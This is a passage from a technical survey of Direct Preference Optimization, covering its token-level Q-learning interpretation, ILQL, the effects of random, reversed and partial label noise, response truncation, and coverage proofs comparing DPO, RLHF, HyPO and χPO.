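Treating the response as one action is a choice, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same loss without it. In their version, the state $s$ is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and the episode finishes with an end marker, a special token that closes the response. Each token may earn a reward $r(s,a)$. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy and its values satisfy

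$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V^*(s')$$

where $s'$ is the state after the new token and $V^*(s)$ is a smoothed maximum of the values available in $s$. The second equation is a bootstrapping equation like those of offline RL. Combining the two gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

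Summing this equation over a complete response cancels every intermediate value. Suppose a response has two tokens, a word and then the end marker, and only the end marker earns a reward, which is 1.5. The prompt has value 1.0, and the state after the first token has value 1.4. The left-hand side is 0 + 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4 for the first token and 1.5 + 0 − 1.4 = 0.1 for the second. The sum is 0.5, which is the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so its value also cancels when DPO compares them, leaving the original DPO loss.

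On this reading, a trained model's raw scores for the next token act as Q-values, and each token has its own implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a salary negotiation and inserted two errors, an offer of 250K instead of 38K and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The DPO model's token rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere, although its training data contained only judgements of whole summaries. This was a qualitative demonstration on a few examples.

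The training calculation stays the same. DPO never estimates the 1.4 in the example, so it neither overestimates that number nor deliberately underestimates it. Satisfying a bootstrapping equation also doesn't show that a model has learned cautious values, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, which would include a model that has had no preference training. They also state that "DPO does not train a policy to maximize reward".

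Two experiments by Rafailov and colleagues fit badly with the idea that DPO's implied values are pessimistic. The first used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step and is equivalent here to searching for high implied value. On Reddit summaries, a search with five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over ordinary generation. Wider searches made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which they interpreted as a sign of overoptimization. If the implied values had been reliable lower bounds, wider searches should have been safer.

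The second experiment tracked implicit rewards during training. The implicit reward, averaged over responses drawn from the reference policy, equals $-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, so it falls below zero as soon as the model changes. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first. Those responses then resemble its samples, so they should lose probability too. In a summarization model with 2.8 billion parameters, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses did fall, while the gap between them grew. Without the initial fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the usual procedure lowers the probability of all the data "in favor of extrapolated responses", which is hard to reconcile with a tendency to stay within the data.

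### Implicit Language Q-Learning

Offline RL for text can include pessimistic values. ILQL, introduced in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022), learns them token by token. One language model imitates the data, and a second has added output layers for $Q$ and $V$. A slowly updated copy of the second model keeps the training targets stable. Learning values usually requires extra layers of this kind with newly initialized weights, as *Q-SFT* (2024) notes, but DPO adds none.

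ILQL trains $Q$ to match the current reward plus the discounted $V$ of the next state, so it bootstraps. It then fits $V$ to the $Q$-values of recorded tokens, using a squared error that counts more when $V$ is too low than too high. This places $V$ near the value of the best recorded choices without using the values of unrecorded tokens. Snell and colleagues also added the value-lowering term from Conservative Q-learning, because the imitating model gives some probability even to very unlikely tokens, whose estimated values may be wrong. At generation time, ILQL adds a multiple of $Q - V$ to the imitating model's score for each token.

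In one test, an agent asked questions to identify a hidden image. It lost a point for each turn in which a separate model could not identify the image, and two points whenever the answerer said "yes" or "no". ILQL scored −5.57, compared with −10.85 for ordinary fine-tuning. A simpler method that learned values without repeated bootstrapping scored −5.91, so bootstrapping accounted for only a small part of the gain.

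A pessimistic method for text can still depend heavily on its reward labels, as ILQL did. Without the yes/no penalty in training, ILQL scored −11.12 on the same test, slightly worse than fine-tuning. On Reddit comments, training it to avoid toxicity gave a perfect toxicity score of 0, while training it to win upvotes gave −5, again worse than fine-tuning at −3.51. Snell and colleagues did not try zero, random or negated rewards, so these results are only a partial counterpart to the robot experiments. The results are compatible with the theory of the survival instinct, because the dialogue data contained many yes/no questions and staying within those data would not have prevented ILQL from asking them.

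### Random and reversed preference labels

The wrong-reward test, which the hopper agents passed with scores above 90, has a simple analogue for DPO. Let $p$ be the share of judgements that favour response A over response B, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their log-ratios, $u_A - u_B$. The average loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\beta\,(\sigma(\beta\Delta) - p)$, which is zero when

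$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The ideal gap is the log-odds of the label divided by $\beta$. This is a derived result, not an experimental one, and it assumes many judgements per pair and a model flexible enough to fit every pair exactly.

Random labels make $p$ equal to 0.5 and the gap zero, so A and B keep the odds they had under the reference policy. Training also starts from the reference policy, where random labels push the model equally in both directions, so the updates cancel on average. Ideally, then, training on random labels returns the reference policy. Reversing every label replaces $p$ with $1-p$, which changes the sign of the gap.

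Suppose A and B are the only responses, the reference policy gives each 50%, and judges prefer A 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO gives A 73% and B 27%, and reversing the labels swaps these probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO makes A about 21,000 times as likely as B, and reversing the labels inverts that ratio.

Partial noise is less damaging. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the observed preference for A drops from 73% to 59%, so training still favors A, but less strongly. The ranking stays correct as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a known correction for noisy labels divides the loss by $1 - 2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of flipped labels. This correction also fails when half the labels are flipped, because the divisor is then zero.

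Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, sampled pairs of responses from a model with 770 million parameters and used a larger reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. They corrupted up to half of the labels before running DPO. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model still beat the model it started from more than half the time on both summarization and dialogue. With completely random labels, its win rate dropped below 50%. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.

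This pattern broadly matches the derivation, except that random labels left the model somewhat worse than the reference policy instead of equal to it, probably because each pair in a finite dataset has only one label, which the model can partly memorize. Other experiments, which flipped only some of the labels, also found that DPO did worse as noise increased. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO won 83.0%, 81.5% and 79.6% of comparisons against a fixed opponent when 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels were flipped, up from 47.7% before preference training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a steeper decline. After two epochs, its DPO models' win rate against models trained on clean labels fell from 50% to 34.5% as more labels were flipped.

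Complete reversal of preference labels is rarer in the literature, but two experiments include it. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) used preference labels to pass on a liking for a particular animal. Models trained with DPO on swapped labels won 2%, 4% and 28% of comparisons with a control model for cats, lions and pandas respectively. Models trained on normal labels generally won well over half. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured how often a 32-billion-parameter model noticed that researchers had injected a concept into its internal activations, minus its rate of false alarms. The score was −11.5 points before preference training. DPO raised it to +14.4 with normal preferences and lowered it to −21.8 with reversed ones. Shuffled preferences gave +0.6, so on this measure training on random labels did not leave the model unchanged. This test measures a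 side effect of training, so it is weak evidence about response quality.

This is unlike the robot results, in which agents trained on negated rewards often did better than the recorded behaviour. A DPO model trained on random labels may still write good answers, but the reference policy could already write them. To demonstrate a survival instinct, an experiment would have to show that a model trained on uninformative labels improves on the reference policy.

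The composition of the dataset can also override the labels when some pairs are compared more often than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The data contained 50 comparisons of the first and third responses but only five of each other pair. DPO made the best response the least likely of the three, at 21%, and lowered the average reward. With ten comparisons of each pair, it raised the average reward. Uneven counts can have this effect without any pessimism, because a model that cannot fit all pairs at once fits the frequent ones at the expense of the others.

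### Early endings and cut-off responses

DPO has no equivalent of the floor value that made pessimistic value iteration favour long episodes in the grid world. In the token-level reading, the value after the end marker is zero whatever the response's length, and the marker is an ordinary token with its own log-ratio.

Responses that exceed a token limit are a closer parallel to interrupted episodes. Training software may cut them off, which removes the end marker. DPO then computes the probability of the remaining opening, which is the total probability of all full responses that begin with it. Raising this probability makes those responses more likely as a group, whereas pessimistic value iteration would treat the cut as the worst possible outcome.

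Cut-offs could still affect length through the labels. Suppose training keeps only the first 500 tokens of each answer, and a judge preferred a 700-token answer to a 200-token one. The long answer loses its end marker, so DPO can't reinforce it. The short answer keeps its marker, and DPO lowers that marker's probability because the answer was rejected. Many such pairs might teach the model to stop less readily. If the judge had preferred the short answer, the same cut-off would favour stopping. The effect would depend on which answer won, whereas the survival instinct favours long episodes under any labels.

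The closest direct test found no obvious harm from truncating responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on only the first part of each response. They report that models trained on the first half or less did about as well as models trained on full responses, or better, and could still produce full answers. They attribute this to the signal separating good from bad responses being mostly in the early tokens. But they shortened both responses in each pair, which removes the contrast between a finished and an unfinished answer that is needed to test the hypothesis. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024) did find that the cut-off length affected DPO's final performance, and settled on 90 tokens.

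DPO can also make the end marker less likely when no responses are truncated. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models for therapy conversations with autistic children on pairs whose responses averaged only 13 to 16 characters. DPO shifted the probability of the end marker, and the shift correlated with overlong outputs and repetition. They attribute the problem to DPO treating all tokens as equally important, which disturbs text unrelated to the preference. A model's failure to stop after DPO therefore does not prove that truncated training data caused it. A cleaner test would hold the preference pairs fixed and vary how often only one response in a pair loses its end marker.

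RLHF can penalize unfinished answers explicitly. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a rule that gives a reward of −1 to any generated summary without an end marker, which encourages concise answers. This reward is close to a floor value, but it penalizes responses that run too long, whereas the floor in the grid world penalized episodes that ended too soon. DPO cannot apply such a rule because it does not generate responses during training.

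### The KL penalty as a form of caution

There is a reasonable case for calling DPO conservative. Li and colleagues treat penalties on distance from the behaviour policy as a form of pessimism in offline RL, and DPO's KL penalty is similar if the reference policy has learned to imitate the preferred responses. In the token-level version, the penalty adds $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ to the reward of every token, which lowers the combined reward most for tokens that are unlikely under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues call this combined reward "conservative".

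This caution differs from a pessimistic value estimate even when the penalty works perfectly. Setting every reward to zero in the token-level equations makes $V^*$ zero in every state, because the reference policy's next-token probabilities add up to one. The model is penalized for choosing an unusual token, but the state that follows is no worse than any other, and the model can continue from there without further penalty by following the reference policy. In the grid world, by contrast, the floor value made the whole lava route unattractive even with zero rewards.

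The KL penalty also does not depend on how many comparisons support a response. A response that the reference policy often produces receives a small penalty even if no judge has compared it, while one that it rarely produces receives a large penalty even after a thousand favourable judgements. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is a thousand times rarer than another under the reference policy needs a reward advantage of about 0.7 to become equally likely. Pessimistic penalties based on counts shrink as evidence accumulates, but the KL penalty does not. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, strengthening the penalty by raising $\beta$ generally failed to reduce the harm from noisy labels and sometimes made summarization worse.

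In practice, DPO may not keep the policy close to the reference policy. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and not during training. Song and colleagues prove that a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy when the data has only partial coverage.

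## Proofs about coverage: what happens to responses missing from the data

The earlier three-response example showed that DPO's loss leaves the probability of an uncompared response open. New numbers help to show where training takes it. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each and C a probability of 0.10, and β is 1. The dataset compares only A with B, and A wins 73% of the time, so the loss is lowest when A is about 2.7 times as likely as B. Many policies meet that condition, including the last two in this table:

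| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| C unchanged | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| C dominant | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.77 |

Where training ends up depends on how the model's parameters tie the responses together. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each response and converts scores to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Each gradient step then raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's alone. Training settles when A's score has risen by 0.5 and B's has fallen by 0.5. C's probability is then 0.10/(0.74 + 0.27 + 0.10), or about 0.09, so it has barely moved. (If A had started at 0.10 and B at 0.80, the same training would have raised C from 0.10 to 0.13, because B would have lost more than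 A gained.)

A language model uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every response, so a change that favours A can also favour C. Suppose A has two paragraphs, B has one and C has six, and training can adjust only one number, $\theta$, which multiplies each response's odds by $e^{\theta}$ per paragraph. To match the 73% preference for A over B, training sets $\theta$ to 1. That multiplies the odds of C against B by $e^5$, about 148, and raises C's probability to 0.90. The model has generalized well if six paragraphs are better than two and overoptimized if they aren't, but no judge has compared them.

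### Global, local and single-policy coverage

Theorists measure this risk by comparing the probabilities of a policy with those of the data source. The proofs below mostly take the reference policy as that source, so the relevant ratio is $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The strongest condition, global coverage, limits the ratio for every possible policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for all } \pi$$

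One possible policy always gives the reference policy's least likely response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is one divided by that response's reference probability. In the example, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 10.

Local coverage applies the same limit only to policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference policy. If the maximum divergence is 0.5, a policy in the example can give C a probability of at most about one half, so the largest ratio falls to about 5. Single-policy coverage, which appeared in the survival instinct theorem, applies the limit only to the policy the learner hopes to match. If that policy always answers A, the ratio is 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

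An ordinary language model formally satisfies global coverage because its softmax gives every response some probability, but the constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ is too large to be useful. If a response has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.1, the response has a probability of $10^{-100}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{100}$.

These conditions describe the source of the data, but a finite dataset can still miss responses that the source covers. In the example, a random pair from the reference policy includes C 19% of the time, so a dataset of five pairs would miss C about 35% of the time.

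### Why DPO needs global coverage

The claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent rests on the implicit reward being right for every response. Song and colleagues regard this as unrealistic, since supervised learning can promise accuracy only on average over the distribution that produced the data. They therefore assume that DPO's implicit reward $\hat r$, after an adjustment for each prompt, is close to the true reward $r^*$ on responses from the reference policy:

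$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

They judge a policy by $J(\pi)$, its average true reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. They prove that if global coverage fails, some policy satisfies the accuracy condition but has $J(\pi) = -\infty$.

The proof uses three responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. Suppose it produces each of these with probability 0.5, their true rewards are equal and β is 0.1. The best policy is then the reference policy itself. Now take a policy whose implicit rewards for both responses are 0.1 too low. The mean squared error is only 0.01, but each response's probability is $e^{-1}$ times what it should be. Together they receive 37%, so the third response receives the other 63%. Since the reference policy never produces the third response, the KL divergence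 is infinite.

The infinity requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model never gives, but the underlying problem remains when the probability is positive. If the reference policy gave the third response a probability of $10^{-100}$, the same policy would still meet the accuracy condition, and its KL penalty would be about 14.5 units of reward. In a second construction by Song and colleagues, a response has a reference probability of $1/n^4$ and an implicit reward that is too high by $n$, which adds only $1/n^2$ to the mean squared error. With $n = 100$ and β = 1, the mean squared error is 0.0001 and the response appears on average once in 100 million samples from the reference policy, yet the trained policy gives it almost every time.

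Global coverage is also enough for a guarantee. Writing $\pi^*$ for the policy with the highest $J$, they show that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

The coverage constant limits how much more often another policy can produce a response with a wrong implicit reward than the data source does. With a constant of 10 and a typical reward error of 0.1, the bound is about one unit of reward, ignoring a numerical factor. With a constant of $10^{100}$, the bound is too large to rule anything out. For real language models, the theorem therefore mainly shows that average accuracy on the data source is not enough to guarantee a good DPO policy. The counterexamples show that bad policies can satisfy the condition, but not that gradient training finds them.

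### What online RL gains from bounded rewards

Song and colleagues assume the same average accuracy for RLHF's reward model. They add one assumption, that the reward model's output always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The RL stage then maximizes a limited reward minus the KL penalty. The resulting policy must do at least as well on this objective as the reference policy, which pays no penalty, and its reward can be at most $2R'$ higher. Therefore

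$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Since the policy cannot leave this region, local coverage is enough. The guarantee has the same form as DPO's, with the local constant for a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ in place of $C_{\text{glo}}$. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

The permitted KL divergence may still be large. With $R' = 1$ and β = 0.1, it is 20, so a policy could put all its probability on a single response that has a probability of about two in a billion under the reference policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors can grow exponentially within a KL limit and conjecture that single-policy coverage would not be enough for RLHF.

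The argument relies heavily on the bound on the reward. Without it, a reward model could give an uncovered response an arbitrarily high score, and RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues justify treating the two methods differently by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize the output of reward models, whereas DPO's implicit reward contains a log-ratio with no natural limit. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee if it considered only policies within the same KL limit. HyPO, their variant of DPO, approximates this by adding a KL penalty measured on newly generated responses. RLHF's advantage in the theorem thus comes from keeping the KL divergence bounded, which is possible with new responses even if nobody labels them.

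### Why a KL penalty does not supply pessimism

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty cannot give DPO the guarantee of a pessimistic learner, because it grows too slowly as a policy moves into poorly covered territory. They measure the movement with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

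A policy that always gives a response whose reference probability is one in a thousand has a KL divergence of log 1000, about 7, and a χ² divergence of about 500. If the response is ten times rarer, the KL divergence rises only to about 9, but the χ² divergence rises to about 5,000, in proportion to the tenfold drop in the number of examples of that response in the data.

Huang and colleagues make the connection exact. If $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the typical error of the learned reward on pairs from the reference policy, its error on responses from another policy is at most about $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}\sqrt{1 + D_{\chi^2}}$. A penalty of $\beta D_{\chi^2}$ grows faster than this error, so the reward that a policy gains from errors alone, after the penalty, cannot exceed roughly

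$$\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}\sqrt{1 + D_{\chi^2}} - \beta D_{\chi^2} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2}{4\beta}$$

however far the policy moves. If a KL penalty replaced the χ² penalty, the error term could outgrow it. A very strong KL penalty could still prevent the policy from exploiting errors, but it would also prevent the policy from learning much.

### How χPO changes DPO's loss

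χPO, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, changes one function in DPO. Let $z$ be the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference policy. DPO uses $\beta \log z$ as the implicit reward. χPO uses

$$\beta\,\phi(z), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and otherwise compares the preferred and rejected responses as before, clipping the difference to keep it within a fixed range.

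The new function comes from the same derivation as DPO. Suppose the penalty on a policy is $\beta$ times the average of some convex function $f(z)$ over responses from the reference policy. For suitable choices of $f$, the best policy satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(z) + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

and the constant cancels, as in DPO. The KL penalty corresponds to $f(z) = z\log z$, whose derivative is $\log z + 1$, which gives DPO. The χ² penalty has $f(z) = \frac{1}{2}(z-1)^2$ and derivative $z - 1$, but its best policy can give some responses exactly zero probability, and the equation then fails. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two penalties together. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as $z$ approaches zero, which keeps every probability positive, and the linear term makes large increases expensive.

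Suppose β is 0.1 and one response needs an implicit reward one unit higher than that of a response whose probability hasn't changed. DPO must multiply the first response's probability by about 22,000. χPO needs to multiply it by only about 9, so the same difference in implicit reward changes the model's behaviour much less.

For any comparison policy $\pi^*$, and with β set to suit it, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies with high probability

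$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J$ is the true average reward without a KL penalty, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible true reward, and $V_{\max}$ limits the differences between implicit rewards. $C^{\pi^*}$ is the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from $\pi^*$, a form of single-policy coverage. No other policy's coverage appears in the bound, which is the kind of guarantee theorists expect from pessimistic offline RL. A developer who doesn't know the right comparison policy in advance can choose β from the other quantities, but the bound then has $C^{\pi^*}$ outside the square root.

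Like DPO's loss, χPO's has no term for a response outside the recorded pairs. In the example at the start of this section, a policy that gives A probability 0.071, B 0.029 and C 0.90 also minimizes χPO's loss. The guarantee therefore also requires implicit reward differences to stay within a limit, $V_{\max}$, for all responses, including unrecorded ones. A limit of 2 would be enough for true rewards between 0 and 1, and it would exclude this policy, whose difference between C and B is about 14. A limit high enough to admit the policy would weaken the guarantee in proportion to $V_{\max}$. The clipping in the loss acts only on recorded pairs, so it cannot enforce the limit for C.

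χPO would not reproduce the survival instinct either, because random labels would ideally leave the relative odds of two responses unchanged, as they do with DPO. χPO's pessimism limits the damage from wrong rewards, but it gives the model no reason to improve on the reference policy when the labels carry no information.

### A case with four responses

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods on a problem with one prompt and four responses, here called safe, good, bad and poor. The learner considers only two reward functions. Both give 0.5 to the safe response and 0 to the poor one. The correct function gives 1 to the good response and 0 to the bad one, and the other function swaps these two rewards.

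With $n$ comparisons, the reference policy gives the good and bad responses a probability of $1/(2n)$ each. For $n = 10$ that is 5%, and there is about a 12% chance that neither appears in any of the ten pairs. The data then fit both reward functions equally well. Suppose the learner breaks the tie the wrong way. With β = 0.1, the resulting policies are:

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
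|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Good | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |

For DPO, the weights before normalization are $0.5e^{5}$, about 74, for the safe response and $0.05e^{10}$, about 1,101, for the bad one. The bad response's higher learned reward outweighs its low reference probability. The true average reward falls from 0.30 under the reference policy to 0.03 under DPO, but rises to 0.36 under χPO. Contrary to pessimism, DPO makes both recorded responses, safe and poor, less likely than before and shifts their probability to the bad response, for which there is no evidence.

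Raising β to 0.5 would solve the problem in this case, bringing DPO's average reward to about 0.34, close to χPO's. The full proof therefore adds a second prompt, on which the safe response is only slightly better than the others. With a large β, DPO is protected against the bad response on the first prompt but learns too little on the second. For any β up to $1/(2\log n)$, there is at least a 6% chance that DPO's loss compared with always giving the safe response is at least 1/16. For any larger β, the loss can still be at least $\log 2/(16\log n)$. χPO's loss on the same problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Halving that loss takes four times as many comparisons, whereas halving a loss proportional to $1/\log n$ requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

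This is a worst case, with an unlucky sample, an unfavourable tie-break and only two candidate reward functions. Neither candidate rates both unseen responses as mediocre, so the learner has to rate one of them as excellent. Real models can represent far more reward functions, and their training doesn't deliberately break ties unfavourably. The example proves that DPO has no general protection against bad extrapolation, but it doesn't show how often bad extrapolation happens.

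### When shared features extrapolate correctly

Changing a model's parameters to fit the data can raise the probability of good unseen responses as well as bad ones. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose rewards depend on two features. The first response has feature values (1, 0), the second (½, ½) and the third (0, 1), and the data contain only comparisons between the first two. Song and colleagues conclude that DPO correctly moves probability to the third response, but the printed reward weights, 10 and 1, would make the first response the best. Their conclusion requires the weights in the opposite order.

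With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. With enough comparisons, the model learns that the second response is 4.5 units better than the first. Moving from the second response to the third changes the features by the same amount, so the model correctly predicts another gain of 4.5. If the reference policy is uniform and β is 1, the trained model gives the third response about 99% of the time, although no judge saw it. Training correctly lowers the probabilities of both recorded responses.

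The ratio of probabilities is therefore too crude a measure of coverage when responses share features. Jiang and Xie describe an alternative for linear models in offline RL, based on whether the data contain every direction in feature space that a policy would use. This measure can be finite even when the ratio is infinite. If the first two responses are equally common in the data, a policy that always gives the third has an infinite ratio to the data source but a feature coverage constant of 10, compared with 2 for a policy that always gives the first. The third response can still be judged from these data, though less easily than the first.

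Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. The 10,000 comparisons involved only the first 50 responses, and the best response was among the other 50. Under both DPO and online RL, the probability of the best response rose while the probability of preferred responses in the data fell.

In a second simulation, they removed the shared features and compared only half of 500 responses. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although nothing in the data showed that those responses were good. But with a separate softmax score for each response, a uniform starting policy and ordinary gradient steps, the total probability of unseen responses can only fall, as C's did in the example. The text calls the first simulation's policies softmax, but the printed formula divides each score by the sum of the scores without exponentiating them.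 If the second simulation used that formula too, the unseen total would rise. The second simulation is therefore weak evidence about language models, whose token probabilities do come from a softmax.

Both groups offer an explanation for why preferred and rejected responses become less likely together, as Rafailov and colleagues observed. This drop accompanied correct generalization in the simulation with shared features and overoptimization in the four-response case. Because the probabilities fall in both cases, telling them apart requires judging the new responses that the model gives.

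### Whether an added supervised loss is enough

A simpler remedy keeps DPO's loss and adds an ordinary supervised term that rewards the model for giving high probability to responses from the reference policy. The combined objective to maximize is

$$\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] - L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

where $L_{\text{DPO}}$ is the average DPO loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. In the example with A, B and C, the average log-probability is −1.06 when C stays at 0.10 and −2.81 when C rises to 0.90. The two policies have the same DPO loss, so the supervised term decides in favour of the one that stays closer to the reference.

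According to Huang and colleagues, groups led by Liu, Cen and Fisch each proposed a version of this method in 2024. It is derived from an explicitly pessimistic problem, which is to find the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. Liu and colleagues proved a single-policy guarantee for the solution, but it is difficult to compute for a language model. The problem becomes easier if the order of the two optimizations is reversed. The learner first finds the reward function under which the best achievable performance is lowest, again taking account of the data, and then uses the best policy for that function. This reversed problem simplifies to DPO with the supervised term.

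The two orders are certain to agree only if the set of candidate reward functions is convex, meaning any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. Huang and colleagues object that the functions a neural network can represent don't form a convex set. In their four-response case, the two candidate policies have the same average log-probability under the reference policy, so the supervised term cannot break the tie between them, whatever its weight. The lower bounds for DPO also apply to the combined method.

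Adding the missing averages to that case shows how much the objection depends on convexity. The equal-weight average of the two reward functions assigns a reward of 0.5 to the safe, good and bad responses. It fits the data just as well and does better on the supervised term than any other weighted average. With β = 0.1, the resulting policy chooses the safe response 83% of the time and the good and bad responses about 8% each. Its true average reward is about 0.50, the same as always choosing the safe response.

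The supervised term produces pessimism when the model can represent a suitable compromise, and may fail when it can't. A large neural network is much more flexible than a model limited to two functions, and might represent something close to the blend even though its set of functions is not convex. The counterexample refutes a general guarantee for the method, but doesn't show whether it works on a particular model and dataset.

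### Preferences that no reward can explain

All of these guarantees assume the Bradley-Terry model. Human preferences can violate it by forming a cycle, as when judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No response then wins every comparison, so theorists look instead for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent.

Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for this goal. They construct two problems in which the reference policy covers the winning policy well, with a ratio of at most 2, and show that every algorithm falls short by a fixed amount on at least one of them, however much data it has. The learner must also know how the winning policy fares against opponents that may be missing from the data. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee under the stronger condition that, for any policy, the data covers some opponent that does nearly as well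 against that policy as any other opponent does. When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, pessimism about missing responses therefore cannot fully make up for missing comparisons.

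## Training experiments on data coverage and added pessimism

Models trained with DPO move far from their reference policies, and their quality often falls once they have moved far enough. Responses missing from the training data may cause this fall, but that is harder to show because noisy labels, long training and shared parameters can have the same effect. Adding pessimism to DPO has helped in some experiments, though mostly in combination with other changes.

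### How far trained models move

Song and colleagues compared DPO with HyPO, their variant with a measured KL penalty, on the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They took two sizes of Pythia, an open research model, and fine-tuned each on human-written summaries to make a reference policy. Both methods then trained for one epoch, a single pass through the preference data. GPT-4 judged the win rates, and each number is an average over three runs:

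| Parameters | Method | Win rate | Score from a reward model | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

At a KL divergence of 69, a typical summary is about $10^{30}$ times as probable under the DPO model as under the reference policy. No summary could exceed 53 tokens, so the probability rises by an average factor of at least 3.7 per token. These moderate changes compound until the reference policy would almost never produce the same exact text. But the text need not be strange, because the KL divergence also rises when a model settles on one of many equally good wordings.

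HyPO reduces this movement by lowering the probability of newly written summaries that have become much more likely than under the reference policy. At 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO's win rate is six percentage points higher than DPO's, a large gain compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.4 points for DPO and 1.9 for HyPO). The gain at 1.4 billion parameters is less certain because the standard deviations are about 2.5 points for both methods. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO still achieves a higher win rate than HyPO on this task.

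When the larger model was trained for five epochs, DPO drifted further from the reference policy than HyPO did, although in theory both methods regularize toward it.

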